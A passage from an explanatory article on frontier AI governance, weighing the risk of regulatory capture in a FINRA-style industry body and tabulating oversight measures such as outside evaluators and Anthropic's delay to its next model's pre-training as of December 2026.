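Capture would probably be a bigger danger in AI than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while a body for frontier AI might have six, each paying a large part of its budget. Even with thousands of members, FINRA's predecessor failed to stop dealers on the Nasdaq stock market from keeping their profit margins artificially wide. The SEC, which supervised the predecessor, corrected the failure only after two outside economists exposed the pattern in 1994. In 1996 it censured the predecessor, which then agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

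City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, also recommends a body like FINRA, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that the industry should design the rules because nobody in government can. It quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who argues that companies govern themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". That motive is weak when the president opposes strict regulation, though companies still have some reason to fear intervention from the states, the European Union and the incoming Congress.

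### What had been carried out by December 2026

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | METR agreed in October, and work has begun |
| Outside evaluators inside OpenAI | Promised by Altman in September |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | Under way |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced on 30 November as an experiment |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every developer | Proposed |
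| Government power to block training | Proposed |
| A FINRA for AI | Proposed |
| An antitrust exemption | Requested |

The delay to Anthropic's next model is the most substantial of these steps. The company moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, but it suggests that Anthropic had useful work to do with the time.

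Anthropic made this sacrifice in the month it first sold shares to the public, when investors had an obvious interest in speed. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.
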